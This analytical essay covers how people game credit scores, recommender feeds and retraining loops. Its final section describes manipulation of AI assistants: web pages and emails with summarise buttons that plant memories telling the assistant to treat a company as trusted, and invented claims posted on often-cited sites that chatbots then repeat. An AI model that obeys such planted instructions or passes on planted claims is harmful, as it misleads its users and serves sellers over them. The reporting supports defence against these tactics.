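It isn't clear whether gaming increased after X's release. Counting posts that beg for engagement before and after August wouldn't be enough, because X announced in July that it would stop paying people who repeatedly did this. Researchers could instead compare requests to copy a link with requests for likes. The published weight is far higher for a copied link than for a like, so if producers respond to the weights, requests to copy a link should have become relatively more common. The new penalty should have discouraged both, so it is less likely to explain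 a change in their ratio. Researchers could make a similar comparison around Twitter's 2023 code release.

### A longer test with real loans

A lender could learn more than X about the harm done by publishing a rule, because it eventually finds out who repaid. It would have to keep the published rule from helping applicants who are judged by a secret one. One way would be to build several rules of similar accuracy that rely on different data, then assign them to different towns at random. The lender would publish the rule in some towns and keep it secret in others, and it could try both standard and robust rules in each group. A published rule that leaked to another town would be of little use there.

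The lender would then need to follow the loans for perhaps two years. The first few months would repeat the Kenyan comparison with more at stake. After that, applicants in the towns with secret rules would have had time to work out what the lender was looking for. If unpaid loans in those towns rose to the level in the towns with published rules, secrecy would only have delayed the gaming, while leaving honest applicants without an explanation. If the difference lasted, its size would show how much the lender lost by publishing, and whether a robust rule made that loss small enough to accept.

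## Do users steer their feeds, and do the feeds follow?

In Kenya, people changed how they used their phones once they could see which behaviour paid. Users of a feed have much less to gain, and most have never seen the ranking rule. A platform can treat clicks as a roughly accurate record of what users want if few of them try to steer the feed, but that record is misleading if many do. In that case, it also matters whether the feed changes the way they intend. Users whose efforts have no effect have a good case for better controls.

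### The music-player experiment

Platforms can't easily find strategic behaviour in their own records, because a like looks the same whether someone enjoyed a song or only wanted more songs of that kind. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, therefore built a music player and varied what people believed about it. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. In these sessions, the player chose songs at random, regardless of what people did.

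The researchers told a random half of the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend new music at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they randomly gave each person one of three descriptions of the algorithm. One said it would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another said it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song, and the third gave no details.

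In the second session, people who had read that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read that listening time mattered. That is about 1.8 times as many (the paper's abstract says 1.9). People who got no details fell about halfway between. The effect on listening time was weaker. People who had read that listening time mattered seemed to vary it more, staying longer with some songs and leaving others sooner, but this could have been chance.

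Promising people recommendations also changed their behavior. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, made three more skips within a song's first five seconds, and clicked the player's other controls about seven more times. They also spent less time on each song, perhaps sacrificing some enjoyment to provide the algorithm with more information.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants trying to please the researchers can't explain most of what they found. Each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, which didn't say what the algorithm would track, so they could hardly have guessed that the researchers expected more clicking. People who read about listening time used likes less, although their instructions never mentioned likes. Age made a difference too. When people expected recommendations, those under 35 skipped many more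 songs, while older people made more use of the other controls.

These arguments are more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the descriptions of the algorithm. If people adapt to an algorithm to get better recommendations, the descriptions should have had the most effect on people who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. People who expected none may have been acting out of habit, as Cen and colleagues suggest, or giving the researchers the data they seemed to want.

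Someone who likes more posts because likes shape their feed may just be reporting their real tastes more fully. But even honest extra feedback can mislead a platform that is comparing two algorithms. If likes rise under the new algorithm, users may prefer it, or they may dislike it and be liking more posts to correct it.

### What people say they do on real platforms

After the experiment, participants answered a survey about whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. One said they had misled the music player by giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear more punk. Some described doing the same on real platforms. One avoids giving a thumbs-up to songs they like, so that similar artists don't fill their feed. Another has many YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect their recommendations. A third clicks "like"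 on videos they dislike, and sometimes leaves the room while one plays, to stop YouTube from identifying their tastes.

To count the strategic users, Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of people as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is rough because results varied a good deal between sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

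The figure was higher in the TikTok survey by Haupt and colleagues, where nearly 60% of respondents said they did something to curate their feeds. About 21% made sure to watch things they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. But the survey covered only 100 Americans, so even if they had been chosen at random, the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. They were recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and most were between 30 and 59, older than the typical TikTok user. Younger users might steer more, although age made no consistent difference to how much people strategised in the music-player experiment. People who earn money from online tasks may also think more than most about how software judges them.

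Fewer people seem to hold back from videos they would enjoy. Haupt and colleagues asked what respondents would do if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record their viewing. Nine said they would watch things they now avoid so as not to clog their feed, and another nine said they would explore more. Ten would watch things they didn't want to be associated with, which may have more to do with embarrassment than recommendations. Fifty-nine would change nothing, including 14 who thought a private mode would make their feed less personal. Going by these answers, between a tenth and a fifth of users hold back because of how watching might change their feed.

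Users can also steer their feeds in the wrong direction. The survey asked people which of several videos they would watch if they wanted TikTok to show them more sport. Most chose videos about cutting beards or losing weight, and more than half explained their choices by what men and women traditionally like. If TikTok's model groups videos differently, people who follow this reasoning will get more videos about beards without getting more sport.

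### How TikTok's feed responds

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how TikTok's feed responds to user behavior without the company's help, using automated accounts on simulated phones. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts, so they could make each new account behave differently and see how its feed changed.

An account first signalled interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. It searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. For comparison, another account skipped everything.

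The researchers then had copies of the interested account signal disinterest for the next 200 videos. Some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". In a preliminary test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was about what an account with no history would see, so the button outweighed the signal from watching the video.

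Over a final 200 videos, some of the copied accounts started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the accounts that resumed watching were shown significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it. They ran the whole sequence five times for each topic.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the feed after signalling interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
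| Its share for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which the button worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TikTok's feed therefore responds quickly to interest and fairly well to disinterest. Kaplan and colleagues see the relapses as a weakness in users' control, but a feed that follows its user should respond when the user starts watching something again. The trouble is that viewing would look the same to TikTok whether someone had taken up cooking again and welcomed the videos, or was trying to give up betting, weakened one evening and didn't want more. Shirali's model describes this problem of impulsive viewing. It gives TikTok a reason to let the button count for longer than a skip, which TikTok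 seems to do.

Real users may have more trouble than these accounts did, because the accounts rejected the topic every time it appeared and few people would be so persistent. The button is also hard to find, since users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video. On the other hand, the accounts never showed an interest in anything new, and doing so might have helped push the old topic out. Some users complain that "Not interested" does nothing, but Kaplan and colleagues point out that a real reduction can still fall short of what people expect. In the preliminary test, nearly one video in six was still about cooking after the accounts had skipped every cooking video.

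### Asking for an interest in words

Skipping and marking videos one at a time is slow and doesn't show users what the system has inferred about them. Instagram now shows people a list of the interests it has inferred from their behaviour and lets them add or remove entries. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe how well this works in *CLEAR*. They all work for Meta, which owns Instagram, so they could run experiments that outsiders can't, but the company also decided what to measure.

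When 393 users checked their lists, they rated about 88.5% of the interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% were based on kinds of videos they said they had watched without being personally interested in them, and another 29% had been passing interests. A system that relies on viewing alone will tend to make both mistakes, and a list that users can read gives them a chance to correct those mistakes.

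On average, Instagram showed users a matching video later the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. In a randomised test, Guo and colleagues switched off the parts of the system that act on new requests, and the share fell by 33.5 percentage points. This suggests that around 46% of requests would have got a match anyway, by luck or through ordinary personalisation, although the two measurements defined a match slightly differently. One matching video a day is also weak evidence that a feed follows its user's requests, since the feed may show hundreds of videos. Stronger evidence is that for 82.6% of users who had made requests, matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations.

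It is less clear how well users can get rid of an interest. Instagram already filtered out interests that users had removed. In another randomised test, it also demoted similar videos, which made removed interests 11.8% less likely to reappear the same day. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how often users still see interests they removed.

People seem to like the videos they ask for more than other recommendations, but spend less time watching them. Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched their requests and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and were slightly more likely to skip them within three seconds. Guo and colleagues didn't randomise this comparison. Instagram may have less practice at choosing good videos on a newly added topic, or people may ask for what they think they ought to watch. Whatever the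 reason, a platform that ranks mainly by watch time has little incentive to follow such requests closely.

Another Meta study compared controls that change the feed with controls that only collect complaints. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write feedback buttons for each post, so that users could say what they disliked about it. In a several-month test with adults in the United States and Canada, some users got only the buttons, while others also got a system that removed or reordered posts in response to their feedback.

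| Change compared with the normal feed | Buttons only | Buttons and reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | no clear change | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | no clear change | −2.74% |

People clicked on the new buttons even when the buttons did nothing, so heavy use of a control doesn't prove that it works. The improvements in the last column are small, but they are averages. Xu and colleagues say that few people volunteer this kind of feedback, so those who did may have seen a much bigger change. Half or more of users may say in surveys that they steer their feeds, but since few volunteer feedback, most of them probably steer by choosing what to watch and like, and make little use of the controls built for the purpose.

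People's stated interests only partly predict what they read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a news app whose users choose their favourite categories when they join. These choices matched users' clicks better than chance, but covered only some of the categories they read most. The app's daily recommendation lists contained 11.3% of the articles people opened, compared with 9.1% for lists drawn at random from the same day's pool. People reached many articles in other ways, such as through headlines, category pages and notifications. Users of an app like this can find what they want without the recommendations, which is easier than retraining them. Avoiding the recommendations is harder on TikTok, where most viewing happens in a single feed.

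### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

A feed that responds to small signals may also respond to signals nobody meant to send. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022 to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. About 18% of this group got a reminder during the campaign, compared with 2% of the control group.

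The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, the group as a whole used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, after the platform had stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign changed the recommender's estimates of what its users liked. The system had shown some people few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence about whether they liked them. When they watched a celebrity's reminder, the system treated this as evidence of interest and began to recommend more celebrity entertainment, along with other videos that celebrity fans tend to watch. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07% over the following eight weeks. In nearly every category, users also became more likely to watch the videos the system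 recommended, which suggests that it had got better at choosing for them.

The system may have wrongly treated a brief response to a bedtime message as a lasting wish for more entertainment. Luo and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, that the system discovered a taste these users really had. Usage figures can't show which explanation is right, because people stay up later both when a feed suits them and when they find it hard to put down. The study didn't measure whether users were better off. Under either explanation, the system learned from people watching the reminder without taking its purpose into account.

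The researchers inferred this mechanism from changes in the feed, and they can't fully rule out that the celebrities made the whole app more appealing. But people didn't watch more live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, and they probably would have if the whole app had become more appealing.

The experiment gives some support to the habit of using a private browser window for one odd video, or not letting a friend search on your phone. A short episode can affect recommendations for weeks. But these results are averages over many users, and they don't show that a single stray click will do lasting damage to a person's feed.

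### A test with a private mode

Many ordinary users probably steer their feeds, mostly by liking, watching and skipping with later recommendations in mind. Feeds on TikTok and Instagram respond, more reliably when users ask for something than when they want to get rid of it. It is much less certain how many people give a feed false information about their tastes, or whether those who steer end up more satisfied.

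A platform could measure how much strategic users distort its data by randomly assigning users to one of two private modes like the one in the TikTok survey. Both modes would hide what users watch from other people, but only the first would also keep it out of their recommendations. Both groups would be free to watch embarrassing videos, so any extra viewing in the first group would come from people who normally hold back to protect their feeds. If the survey is right, 10% to 20% of users should show this extra viewing. If the two groups watched much the same things, platforms could worry less about strategic users distorting their data.

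To find out whether steering a feed is worth the effort, researchers would need to ask real users at the start what they want more and less of. The platform could then give working controls to half of them immediately and to the rest six months later. Before the second half got theirs, outside researchers would check how far each person's feed had moved towards what they asked for, how much effort it took, and whether they were glad of the change. If people got the feed they asked for but were no happier with it, better controls would do less good than their supporters expect.

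## Do repeated rounds of response settle down?

When a user steers a feed, the operator retrains the feed on the new behaviour, and the user then responds to the retrained version. Lenders and applicants go through the same cycle more slowly. If the cycle settles down, people can get used to one rule and the operator can find out how well it works, though the rule isn't necessarily a good one. If it doesn't, each version is out of date soon after release.

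### Stable rules and best rules

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that change the data they are later tested against. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification, where applicants change their data to suit a lender's rule, is a special case.

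A stable rule has the lowest error of any rule on the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The best rule has the lowest error when each rule is tested on the data that people would produce in response to that rule. If *D(θ)* is the data people produce under rule *θ*, a stable rule *θₛ* is the *θ* that minimises

error(*θ*, *D(θₛ)*),

while the best rule minimises

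error(*θ*, *D(θ)*).

An example adapted from the paper shows how stable predictions can differ from the best ones. Suppose that 60% of football fans and 40% of other people would click on a video if the platform treated everyone alike, but the platform shows it more prominently to people it expects to click. For every 10 points by which the predicted click rate is above 50%, the actual rate rises by 3 points, and it falls in the same way below 50%. The stable predictions are about 64% for fans and 36% for others, and both match the actual rates. The best predictions are 75% and 25%, although the actual rates would then be 67.5% and 32.5%. The exaggerated predictions push the two groups further apart, which makes individual clicks easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225.

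*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this steering, as opposed to learning what people already want. The theory's best rule is therefore best only for an operator that wants accurate predictions. Viewers may have no reason to want a platform to make them more predictable.

### When retraining converges

Suppose a lender would give phone calls a weight of 1 if nobody gamed its rule. The more weight it gave them last time, the more gaming there is in its new data, and the less useful calls appear. Each retraining sets

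new weight = 1 − *r* × last weight,

where *r* measures how strongly people respond.

With *r* = 0.5, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and settles near 0.667. Each round halves the distance to that value. With *r* = 1.2, the weight goes from 1 to −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and 1.59, and the swings keep growing. A negative weight means that the lender now penalises the calls it used to reward. A stable weight of about 0.45 exists, but retraining moves the weight away from it.

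Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable rule if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is people's sensitivity, the most that the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The loss is the operator's measure of error, and *γ* is its curvature, a lower bound on how sharply it rises as the rule moves away from the one that fits the data best. The smoothness *β* is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the rule changes by one unit. High curvature keeps the retrained rule from moving far when the data shift. Each round, the distance to the stable rule shrinks to at most *εβ*/*γ* of what it was. In the lender's example, with squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are equal and *ε* is *r*, so the condition is that *r* is below 1.

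If people respond abruptly, there may be no stable rule. When a navigation app predicts a quiet road, drivers fill it, and when the app predicts a jam, they stay away. If every driver switches at the same point, the app will be wrong whatever it predicts. Cutoffs can cause similar jumps, because an applicant just close enough to the cutoff fakes all the missing points, while an applicant one point further below does nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in standard models of perfectly rational applicants, stable rules can disappear as soon as some applicants don't game the rule.

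An operator can make convergence more likely by changing its rule less at each step. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of *δ*, the lender divides each new weight by 1 + *δ*, and retraining converges if *r* is below 1 + *δ*. A penalty of 1 makes the example with *r* = 1.2 converge. The weight goes from 1 to −0.1, 0.56, 0.16 and 0.40, and settles near 0.31. This is lower than the stable weight without the penalty, 0.45, but the lender can work out that weight from two retrainings without the penalty. The first changes the weight by −1.2 and the second by +1.44. The second change is −1.2 times the first, so the lender can infer *r* and use it to calculate the stable weight.

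Keeping old data also helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several past rounds converges for a wider class of problems than retraining on only the latest round. If the lender with *r* = 1.2 retrained on an equal mix of its last two rounds of data, its weight would swing less and less and approach 0.45.

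*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, without the usual conditions, that an operator reaches stability if it uses a learning method with low regret. Low regret means that over time the method does almost as well as the best fixed rule would have done on the same data. The guarantee has to allow for a mixture of rules because some problems have no single stable rule.

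### Why a stable rule can be a poor one

Stability guarantees only that the operator sees no reason in its own data to change the rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the rule with the highest error once people have responded. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable rules are close to the best ones when people respond weakly to changes in the rule, but that is also when gaming matters least.

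Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect people, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, the bank's forecast of default could be perfectly accurate because the interest rate the bank charged ruined the borrower.

Gaming also prevents the operator from telling a naturally high score from a skilfully gamed one. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that this gets worse as the stakes rise. People's behaviour then reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action (what they would do if nobody were scoring them). The operator can't recover the lost information by retraining the system.

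Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, conclude that an operator should give gameable data less weight than the best fit to its current data would. In their illustration, the weight is 1 before anyone games, 0.7 at the stable rule and 0.6 at the best rule. The weight of 0.7 fits the current data best, and errors barely change near a best fit, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost no error at first. It also gives people less reason to game, which makes everyone's data more informative.

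A simple version of their model shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose that natural actions and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are unrelated. Gaming adds *s* × *w* × ability to a person's natural action, where *w* is the weight and *s* is the size of the stakes. Retraining then sets the next weight to

1/(1 + *s*²*w*²),

and the average squared error is

(1 − *w*)² + *s*²*w*⁴.

The first term is the error from underusing the data, and the second is the error from gaming. The operator would get an error of 1 by ignoring the data and giving everyone the average score.

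| | Ordinary stakes (*s* = 1) | Three times the stakes | Ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable weight | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Error with the stable weight | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Error with the best weight | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Retraining from a weight of 1 | Settles at 0.68 | Swings between 0.13 and 0.87 | Swings between 0.01 and 0.99 |

Higher stakes make the score less informative and can stop retraining from settling. At three times the stakes, the error is about 5.2 whenever the weight reaches 0.87, so the operator would have a much smaller error by ignoring the data. Choosing the best weight instead of the stable one changes the error much less.

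The best weight is also hard to keep. At ordinary stakes, an operator that uses 0.59 will collect data on which 0.74 appears to be the better weight, so routine retraining would raise the weight again. Frankel and Kartik also point out that a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, even if all banks would get better data by using less of it. They suggest that this could justify government intervention.

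### What simulations and real systems show

Most of the evidence on convergence comes from simulations. Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 records from a public credit data set and let simulated applicants change three of the ten measures, including their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the measures were hard to fake and diverged when faking them was very easy. Only the weakest response they tried met the condition that guarantees convergence in theory, so retraining can settle even when that condition isn't met. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining sometimes converged slowly or not at all, which is one reason they prefer a rule that allows for gaming from the start.

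Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, simulated five publishers who rewrite their pages to get cited by an AI search engine. They ran each version of the game 500 times, for up to 1,000 rounds each. When the engine gave all the credit to the page closest to its answer, the publishers hardly ever settled. When it divided the credit more gradually and drew on all five pages, they settled every time. But users often got more relevant answers and citations from the unstable, winner-takes-all version. The publishers did better in the versions that divided credit more gradually, because they could stay closer to what they had wanted to write.

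*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a platform that occasionally tries something new on users who adjust how much they watch. In the long run, the platform settles on one recommendation. Such a feed would be stable, but the result doesn't show that users would like it.

Real platforms only partly meet the theory's assumptions. The original guarantee requires people to respond weakly to the rule, but a large platform's ranking strongly affects what people watch. Hardt argues that retraining can still work, as long as some part of people's behaviour doesn't depend on the ranking. Suppose viewing time is 90% the platform's last prediction and 10% the time the video's quality merits. If the platform predicts 60 minutes for a video that merits 20, retraining lowers the prediction to 56 minutes after one round, about 39 after seven and 24 after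 twenty-two.

This result is encouraging, but the part that doesn't depend on the ranking may not be quality. A misleading thumbnail attracts people wherever the video appears, so a system that learns from clicks could settle on promoting such videos. If producers change their thumbnails between rounds, the signal that retraining is supposed to find keeps changing too.

The basic theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But people remember old rules and tricks, and old behaviour continues to affect recommender systems, as it did after the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied. Zhu and colleagues find that when users and producers both adapt, where a market settles can depend on where the market started and how fast each side adjusts.

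Lenders also see repayment only from the people they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on this partial record can mislead the lender and undermine the guarantee of convergence. A lender that wrongly rejects a group of applicants gets no new data to correct the mistake. It could accept a few of them at random to find out whether they repay, but it would lose money on any who defaulted.

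Few operators design their systems with these long-run effects in mind. De Pasquale and colleagues describe users, producers and the recommender as linked feedback loops, and note that engineers don't traditionally build recommenders this way. Methods that learn to plan for the long term remain largely experimental. Google was still releasing several search spam updates a year in 2026, which suggests that its contest with spammers hasn't settled. New spam tools could have kept the contest going, though, even if retraining alone would have converged.

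### The case for lowering the stakes

Like Campbell, pessimists expect heavy reliance on a number to corrupt it, and they believe no fixed score can stay useful if the stakes are high enough. The table above partly supports them. At ten times the stakes, even the best weight removes less than a quarter of the error the operator would have without any data. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should stay continuously involved with the systems they use instead of looking for an equilibrium.

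Defenders of scores can reply that the table covers a single measure that everyone can game. An operator with several measures can rely more on those that are hard to fake, or combine measures that the same honest effort raises, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's grading example. Even a poor score may be better than none. The pessimists' remedies are therefore most useful where people have a lot to gain and the operator has few measures it can trust.

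The most direct remedy is to make each score matter less. In the table, reducing the stakes from triple to ordinary cuts the lowest possible error from 0.56 to 0.29, far more than the operator gains by choosing the best weight. A lender could start with small loans and increase them as borrowers repay. Sharing a score with fewer organisations would also help, since Frankel and Kartik find that each new observer can worsen the information existing observers get. A borrower has more reason to fake a credit score if landlords and employers also check it. But an operator can't always reduce what people stand to gain, and a small first loan is little use to someone who needs to replace a van.

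Human review can reduce the value of faking without reducing the size of the loan. In the earlier example, a loan was worth $500, faking a point cost $10, and the lender had to raise its cutoff from 600 to 650. Suppose applicants who reach the cutoff must now also pass an interview, which one in five unqualified applicants and nine in ten qualified ones would pass. An unqualified applicant then expects to gain $100 from reaching the cutoff and will fake at most 10 points, so a cutoff of about 610 is enough. Qualified applicants with scores between 600 and 610 still have good reason to fake the missing points, but those between 610 and 650 no longer have to.

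But the lender has to pay the interviewers, and it loses a tenth of its good customers. Applicants can also learn to game an interview. If coaching helped half of the unqualified applicants pass, reaching the cutoff would be worth $250 to an unqualified applicant, and the lender would have to raise the cutoff to about 625.

A lottery makes small differences in score less important. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) describes a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims are certain to get the resource and those ranked just below them enter a weighted draw for the rest. Suppose an agency has 100 grants of $1,000. With a strict ranking, moving from 101st place to 100th is worth $1,000. If the agency gives grants to the top 80 and draws the other 20 from the next 60 people with equal chances, moving into the draw is worth about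 $333, and moving from the draw into the top 80 is worth about $667. Weighting the draw toward people with stronger claims would make both steps smaller.

A lottery doesn't remove the reason to game, and it replaces one threshold with two. More people may therefore be close enough to a threshold to try, although each has less to gain. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that random allocation can make decisions more accurate and reduce what people spend on gaming. Some people will lose the draw to others with weaker claims, which is hard to justify if the scores are reliable. But if people have learned to game the scores, a strict ranking will also reject some people with the strongest claims in favour of those who are best at gaming.

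## Does AI make gaming cheaper than guarding against it?

In the examples so far, the cost of gaming was fixed. Faking a point of credit score cost the lender's applicants $10, so a cutoff of 650 kept the unqualified ones out. If AI cut that cost to $1 a point, the cutoff would have to be 1,100 to keep them out, which is higher than American credit scores go. The spammer's $3,000 website took three months to pay for itself. If AI could build the same website for $30, the website would pay for itself in a day.

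AI also makes guarding against gaming cheaper, because software can now read every application, check a claim against other sources or ask users what they want. All four views depend on how the cost of gaming compares with the cost of guarding against it.

### How sellers reach an AI assistant

Someone who asks ChatGPT which accounting software to buy is using a recommender system. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools turn the question into a web search, rank and filter the results, and have a language model write an answer from the pages that remain. Most of the ten tools in the study cited between 7 and 15 pages per question. Users see a finished answer instead of a list of links to compare, so a seller gains a lot by getting a page among those cited.

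PPC Land reports that a company could get Google's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, to call it the best in its field by publishing an article that said so, even on its own website. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms selling help with getting into AI answers, at advertised starting prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month.

Assistants also keep memories between conversations, such as a user's preferred writing style, past projects and standing instructions. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that over 60 days its security researchers had found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant memories that favoured them. Typically, a web page or email offered a button to summarise an article, and clicking it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies, including one that sold security products, were real businesses in fields such as finance,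 health and law. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools that anyone can add to a website.

A planted memory is worse than an ordinary advertisement because the assistant treats the seller's request as the user's own preference. But Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Users who think to check an assistant's memories can also delete any they don't recognise. The researchers found the 50 attempts in email traffic, so they may have missed many others on web pages.

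### Posts about things that don't exist

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in 2026 how little work it can take to influence a chatbot's answer. Germain published a page on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated its claims about Germain's talent. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says this took about 20 minutes. It adds that hardly anyone searches for this subject, so the page had almost no competition.

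Liu and colleagues ran a more systematic test in March and April 2026. They first asked the ten tools 120 questions and recorded which sites the answers cited. Depending on the tool, 20 sites supplied between 21% and 71% of all citations, and many of those sites let anyone post. They then used ordinary accounts on nine such sites to publish articles about an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up details, so the researchers could tell when an answer used it. They asked every tool the same questions each day for a week.

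| Subject | Tools that cited a post within a week | Answers that linked to a post | Answers that repeated a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited a post on that subject, from the day each tool first cited one. Over the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers linked to a post. Grok linked to posts about the invented concept in 30 of 32 answers and repeated made-up details in 17. Perplexity linked to them in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the details, and DeepSeek never cited any of the posts.

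It therefore seems easy to plant a claim on a subject nobody else has written about, and much harder on one with plenty of other material. Liu and colleagues can't be sure that competing material was the reason for the difference, because the three subjects also led to different kinds of question. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* adds that none of the subjects was a real brand or product. Sellers in crowded markets may find AI answers harder to influence than these results suggest.

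Where articles appeared mattered more than how many articles there were. In five comparisons about little-known places, an article on a site that the tools often cited always showed up first. On rarely cited sites, the best result took 20 articles, and 40 articles on a website the researchers hosted got no citations in a week. Germain's personal website did better, perhaps because it was already established. Extra articles on an often-cited site brought diminishing returns. One article got 24 citations and 20 articles got 128, although each batch covered a different invented subject.

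The researchers also paid a service $14 to publicise an invented research technique. The service published 13 posts in 28 minutes, at about a dollar each, and the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them within the next hour. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

Many private individuals are also easy to lie about because little has been written about them. The FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was an American football player (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims.

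Planted claims can be slow to disappear. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later. In 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin disease, "bixonimania". Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT later said the disease was probably made up, then said a few days afterwards that it was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

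### Google's rule and its limits

On 15 May 2026 Google widened the definition of spam in its search rules to include attempts to manipulate its AI answers. The old definition mentioned only rankings. Google called the change a clarification, according to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

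The rule depends on purpose, which Google has to infer. Companies have always been free to call themselves the best on their own websites, and an article that does this may be ordinary advertising or an attempt to influence an AI answer. Google can penalise a site that exists only to mislead its systems, but it can hardly remove a large public platform because some people plant claims there. Liu and colleagues describe this as a gap between two sets of controls. One company decides what people may publish, another decides what its AI tool cites, and neither checks posts for the other's purposes.

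In October 2026, Google extended its advice to site owners on preventing spam by users to cover tools that let people publish generated content (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why manipulation is difficult to stop at its source.

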